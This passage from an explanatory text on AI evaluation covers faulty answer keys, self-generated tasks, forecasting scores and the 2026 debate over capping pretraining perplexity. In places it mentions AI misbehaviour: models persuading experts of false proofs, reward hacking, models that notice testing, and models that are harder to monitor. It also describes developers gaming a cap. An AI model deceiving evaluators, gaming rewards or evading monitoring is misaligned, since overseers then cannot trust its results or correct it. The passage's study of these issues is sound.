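Experts graded the resulting proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. The model fully solved 20, including 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition, where it scored 118 out of 120 and the best human score was 90. All 20 solutions had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. Its assessments agreed well with the experts' grades, but only on a small number of competition problems, which have short solutions and familiar standards of proof. Wood warns that in research it will often be easier for a model to persuade people that it has a proof than to find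 one.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also make mistakes, which a strong model can expose. For *TheoPhysEval*, physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations they had solved themselves. A typical calculation would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that a program could grade a model's answers without a judge.

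GPT-6-Astra, with web access, at first appeared to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. Two other questions left a convention open, so the researchers adjusted the answer key to accept the different choices the models had made. GPT-6-Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and the one problem it missed has an intended solution that involves some play on the wording of the question.

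A faulty answer key lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 of 100 problems, its errors are spread evenly, and no model makes the same errors. A model that solves all 100 problems then loses 10 points, while one that solves 50 loses 5.

| True accuracy | Score with the faulty key | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
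| 50% | 45% | 55 | 5 |
| 90% | 81% | 19 | 9 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 10 |

When an answer key contains errors, stronger models have a larger share of correct answers among those marked wrong, from almost none for the weakest model to all of them for a perfect one. If some weaker models make the same errors as the key, they gain points for them, and the ranking can reverse, as it can when a weak judge supplies the answers.

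Rechecking the answers of a strong model that were marked wrong is therefore an efficient way to find errors in a key. But it can only raise that model's score, because nobody rechecks an answer that matches the key, even when both are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* could contain such shared errors, because some of the physicists used AI tools to work out their solutions. An expert who has seen a model's confident derivation may also be too quick to accept it.

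The corrected scores still leave the order of the best models uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, and GPT-6-Astra solved those and three more. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time. With a gap this small, even one undetected error in the answer key matters. To estimate how many errors remain, experts would have to re-solve a random sample of the problems, including ones where the model and the key agree, without seeing either answer.

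## New problems, new text and later events as tests

The experts in the previous section had to work out each answer themselves, and some got it wrong. Four other sources of questions also provide the answers. A program can choose an answer and build a problem around it, and contests publish new problems with tests or solutions. Later events show whether forecasts were right, and new text shows which word follows each passage. All four can supply questions that weren't in a model's training data, but each measures something narrower than general ability.

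### Problems built from their answers

A program can write a quadratic equation with known solutions by picking the solutions first, so nobody needs to label the answer. If it picks 2 and −5, it multiplies out (x − 2)(x + 5) = 0 to get x² + 3x − 10 = 0, and the model has to recover the two solutions from that equation.

The equations still have to be new to the model. If the program picks whole-number solutions from −10 to 10, it can make only 231 different equations, and a model could have seen all of them in training. Picking from −1,000 to 1,000 allows about two million, but they all have whole-number solutions. A model that tries whole numbers until one works would score 100% and then fail on x² + 3x − 9 = 0, whose solutions aren't whole numbers. Testing it on 100,000 generated equations would make the standard error very small, but the result would apply only to the kind of equation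 the program can generate.

### Tasks a model sets for itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that writes its own coding tasks and learns by solving them. The model proposes a program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The system can then hide the program, the input or the output. The examples here use a program f that squares a number and adds 1.

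| Task | The model sees | The model must find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that gives 10, such as 3 or −3 |
| Induction | Pairs such as 1 → 2, 2 → 5 and 3 → 10 | A program that also fits pairs it has not seen |

Running the code settles each task without a judge or an answer key, but it shows only what a program returns, not whether the program is correct. Suppose the model generates a task that asks for the output of the faulty leap-year function from the section on code when the input is 1900. The right answer is True because the function returns True, even though 1900 was not a leap year. A model could answer every question of this kind correctly and still classify 1900 as a leap year.

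The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty. The reward is zero if every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. As the model gets better at solving tasks, it has to propose harder ones to keep earning this reward, so its success rate on its own tasks may not rise.

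A simple formula shows the problem. Let θ be the model's ability and d the difficulty of a task, and suppose that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a task in place of the second competitor. The numbers below are made up.

| Case | Ability θ | Difficulty d | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Better model, harder tasks | 1 | 1 | 50% |
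| Much better model, much harder tasks | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| No improvement, easier tasks | 0 | −1 | 73% |

The best model has the lowest success rate, and the unimproved model scores highest on the easier tasks. *Absolute Zero* measured progress with standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. A seven-billion-parameter version that started from a coding model gained about ten points in average accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from tasks it sets itself, but the improvement was measured with labelled tests.

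A developer without labelled tests could keep some first-round tasks out of training and give them to every later version. The developer could also use item response theory, which estimates model abilities and task difficulties together from many overlapping results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the index uses this method to put many benchmarks on one scale, even though not every model has taken every test. The old and new rounds must share some tasks or models. Otherwise, adding 1 to every ability and difficulty in the new round would leave all the predicted success rates unchanged, so the developer could not tell from the results whether the new models were better.

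### Problems published after training ended

Contests and examinations produce new problems on known dates, so evaluators can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, does this with problems from the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LiveBench, from the same year, covers more subjects and draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month.

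Dates can also reveal contamination. LiveCodeBench found that DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones. If the later problems had simply been harder, models with later training data should have struggled with them too.

New problems give less protection against contamination as newer models are trained on later data. LiveCodeBench's sixth release covers problems up to April 2025, so a model with training data from 2026 could have seen every problem in it. Even a recent problem may not be new to the model, because contest authors sometimes reuse old ideas, and a model with web access can look up a solution posted yesterday.

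Restricting the test to the newest problems also makes it smaller. With 40 new problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of 6.3 points, about twice as large as on the 164 problems of HumanEval. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a larger test that may include problems from the model's training data and a smaller one that probably doesn't.

As with self-made tasks, scores from different months may not be comparable, because the problems may have become harder or easier. If an old model scored 60% in spring and a new one scores 66% in autumn, the evaluator should run the old model on the autumn problems. Running the new model on the spring problems would be less reliable, because its training data may include them.

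### Forecasts and the Brier score

The outcome of a future event cannot be in any training data. An evaluator can ask for a probability now and score it once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score from the section on confidence. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

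Suppose the event's real chance is p. The expected score is then

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance, so a forecaster can get a better score just by answering more predictable questions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly tests models and people on events that have not happened yet and adjusts the scores for question difficulty. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). It projected from the trend at that time that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January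 2028. The 2026 models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the reported gap probably overstates today's.

Detecting such a gap takes many questions. If the difference between two forecasters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, it would take 225 independent questions to bring the standard error of the average difference down to 0.01, half the gap. Questions are often not independent, because one election can settle dozens of them. The evaluator also has to wait for the outcomes, and by the time a five-year forecast can be scored, the model that made it will be obsolete. A model can also score well without any forecasting skill by copying the price on a prediction market.

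### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Some errors are visible immediately. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will fail. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

The evaluator can calculate in advance how much this inconsistency will worsen the score. If the bill passes, the two forecasts have an average Brier score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. If it fails, the average is (0.49 + 0.25)/2 = 0.37. Consistent forecasts of 60% and 40% would have scored 0.16 or 0.36, which is 0.01 better in both cases. In general, if the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 + δ or 1 − δ, the inconsistency adds δ²/4 to the average score, whether or not the event occurs.

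Other checks use other rules of probability. An event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December, and two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. A model should also give the same answer when the same question is worded differently.

A model can pass all these checks and still make inaccurate forecasts. A model that gives 50% to every event and 50% to its negation passes the negation check and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 90% to events that never happen and 10% to their negations also passes, but has a worse score of 0.81. The rules of probability only constrain how forecasts relate to one another, so these checks cannot detect an error that affects all the forecasts consistently.

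Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Evaluators can therefore use consistency as an early signal while they wait for outcomes. But the relationship may not hold after training, because a model rewarded only for consistency could learn to answer 50% every time, much as models trained on majority votes learned to repeat one answer.

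### Predicting new text

An evaluator can also test a language model on its basic task of predicting the next token. Any text that someone else wrote can serve as a test, because each token is the correct answer for the prediction made just before it. The text must not be in the training data, so it should be new or private.

The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has T tokens and the model gave the token that actually came at position t the probability p_t, then

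perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_t )

The exponent is the negative log-likelihood from the section on confidence, now computed on someone else's text instead of the model's own. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128. The average log probability is −(log 128)/4, or about −1.213, and the perplexity is exp(1.213), or about 3.36. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect prediction would give 1.

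Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If another model gave the same text the same probability, 1/128, but split it into two tokens, its perplexity would be √128, or about 11.3, even though it predicted the text equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. The type of text also matters, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than poetry.

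Lower perplexity also does not mean that a model is more truthful. If people often write that 1900 was a leap year, a good predictor will give that false statement a high probability in the places where people would write it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, perplexity became the subject of a debate about how to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued for using the metric to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field would agree on common limits (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity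 As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Greg Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The measurements cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and reported the logarithm of perplexity, usually called the loss. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

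It is doubtful that the models' abilities also grew seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that two capability indexes show no matching break in their trends. It describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning at length. Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers that unlikely, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested it and that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data.

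The case for the metric is that it summarises many abilities in one number and saturates less easily than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A sudden drop could be a sign of new abilities that no existing test covers.

Researchers cannot predict from a model's loss which new abilities it will have. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki linked a loss below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a loss of about 0.76 to solutions of long-standing open problems. Researchers established these links only after seeing the models. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody yet knows what they will be or how to test for them.

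He also points out that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lowest possible loss on this code were 0.60, the internal model would have removed 18% of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.70, the figure would be 48%. The same drop in loss could therefore be a modest improvement or a very large one.

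### Kaplan's figures and objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher scores are better. The figures below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

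| Company | Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
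| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on capability needs an upper bound, but Kaplan says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

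Among models trained in similar ways, loss is more informative. Seven Anthropic models of 2026 have both a loss and an index figure (the five in the table, Fable 5.1 and another internal model). In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index. This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost everything about the models improved during the year, and any two measures that improve over time will tend to agree.

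The index is also imperfect, because it combines benchmark scores, which contamination, faulty tests and reward hacking can all distort. But these errors would have to be very large and favour the later models to explain a 22-point rise at constant loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the pattern would hold, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

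The second objection is that developers could game a cap by making their model score worse than it deserves, the reverse of what they want on most tests. A developer could raise the loss without weakening the finished model by changing the end of pretraining or adding another training objective. Kaplan argues that this would cost almost nothing, since customers do not pay for low loss, whereas lowering the index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as gaming.

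Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Faulty rewards can teach a model to pursue scores, as the examples of reward hacking showed. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the model with the strongest pretraining. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak support, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

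The first two objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements and acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also want broader limits, but they think even a simple cap on perplexity would be better than none, and that a third party could easily build a shared dataset for all companies. Base models would be much easier to compare if that dataset were private text written after the models were trained, and the third party scored them on it per character. Comparing finished models would still require tests of what they can do after reinforcement learning.
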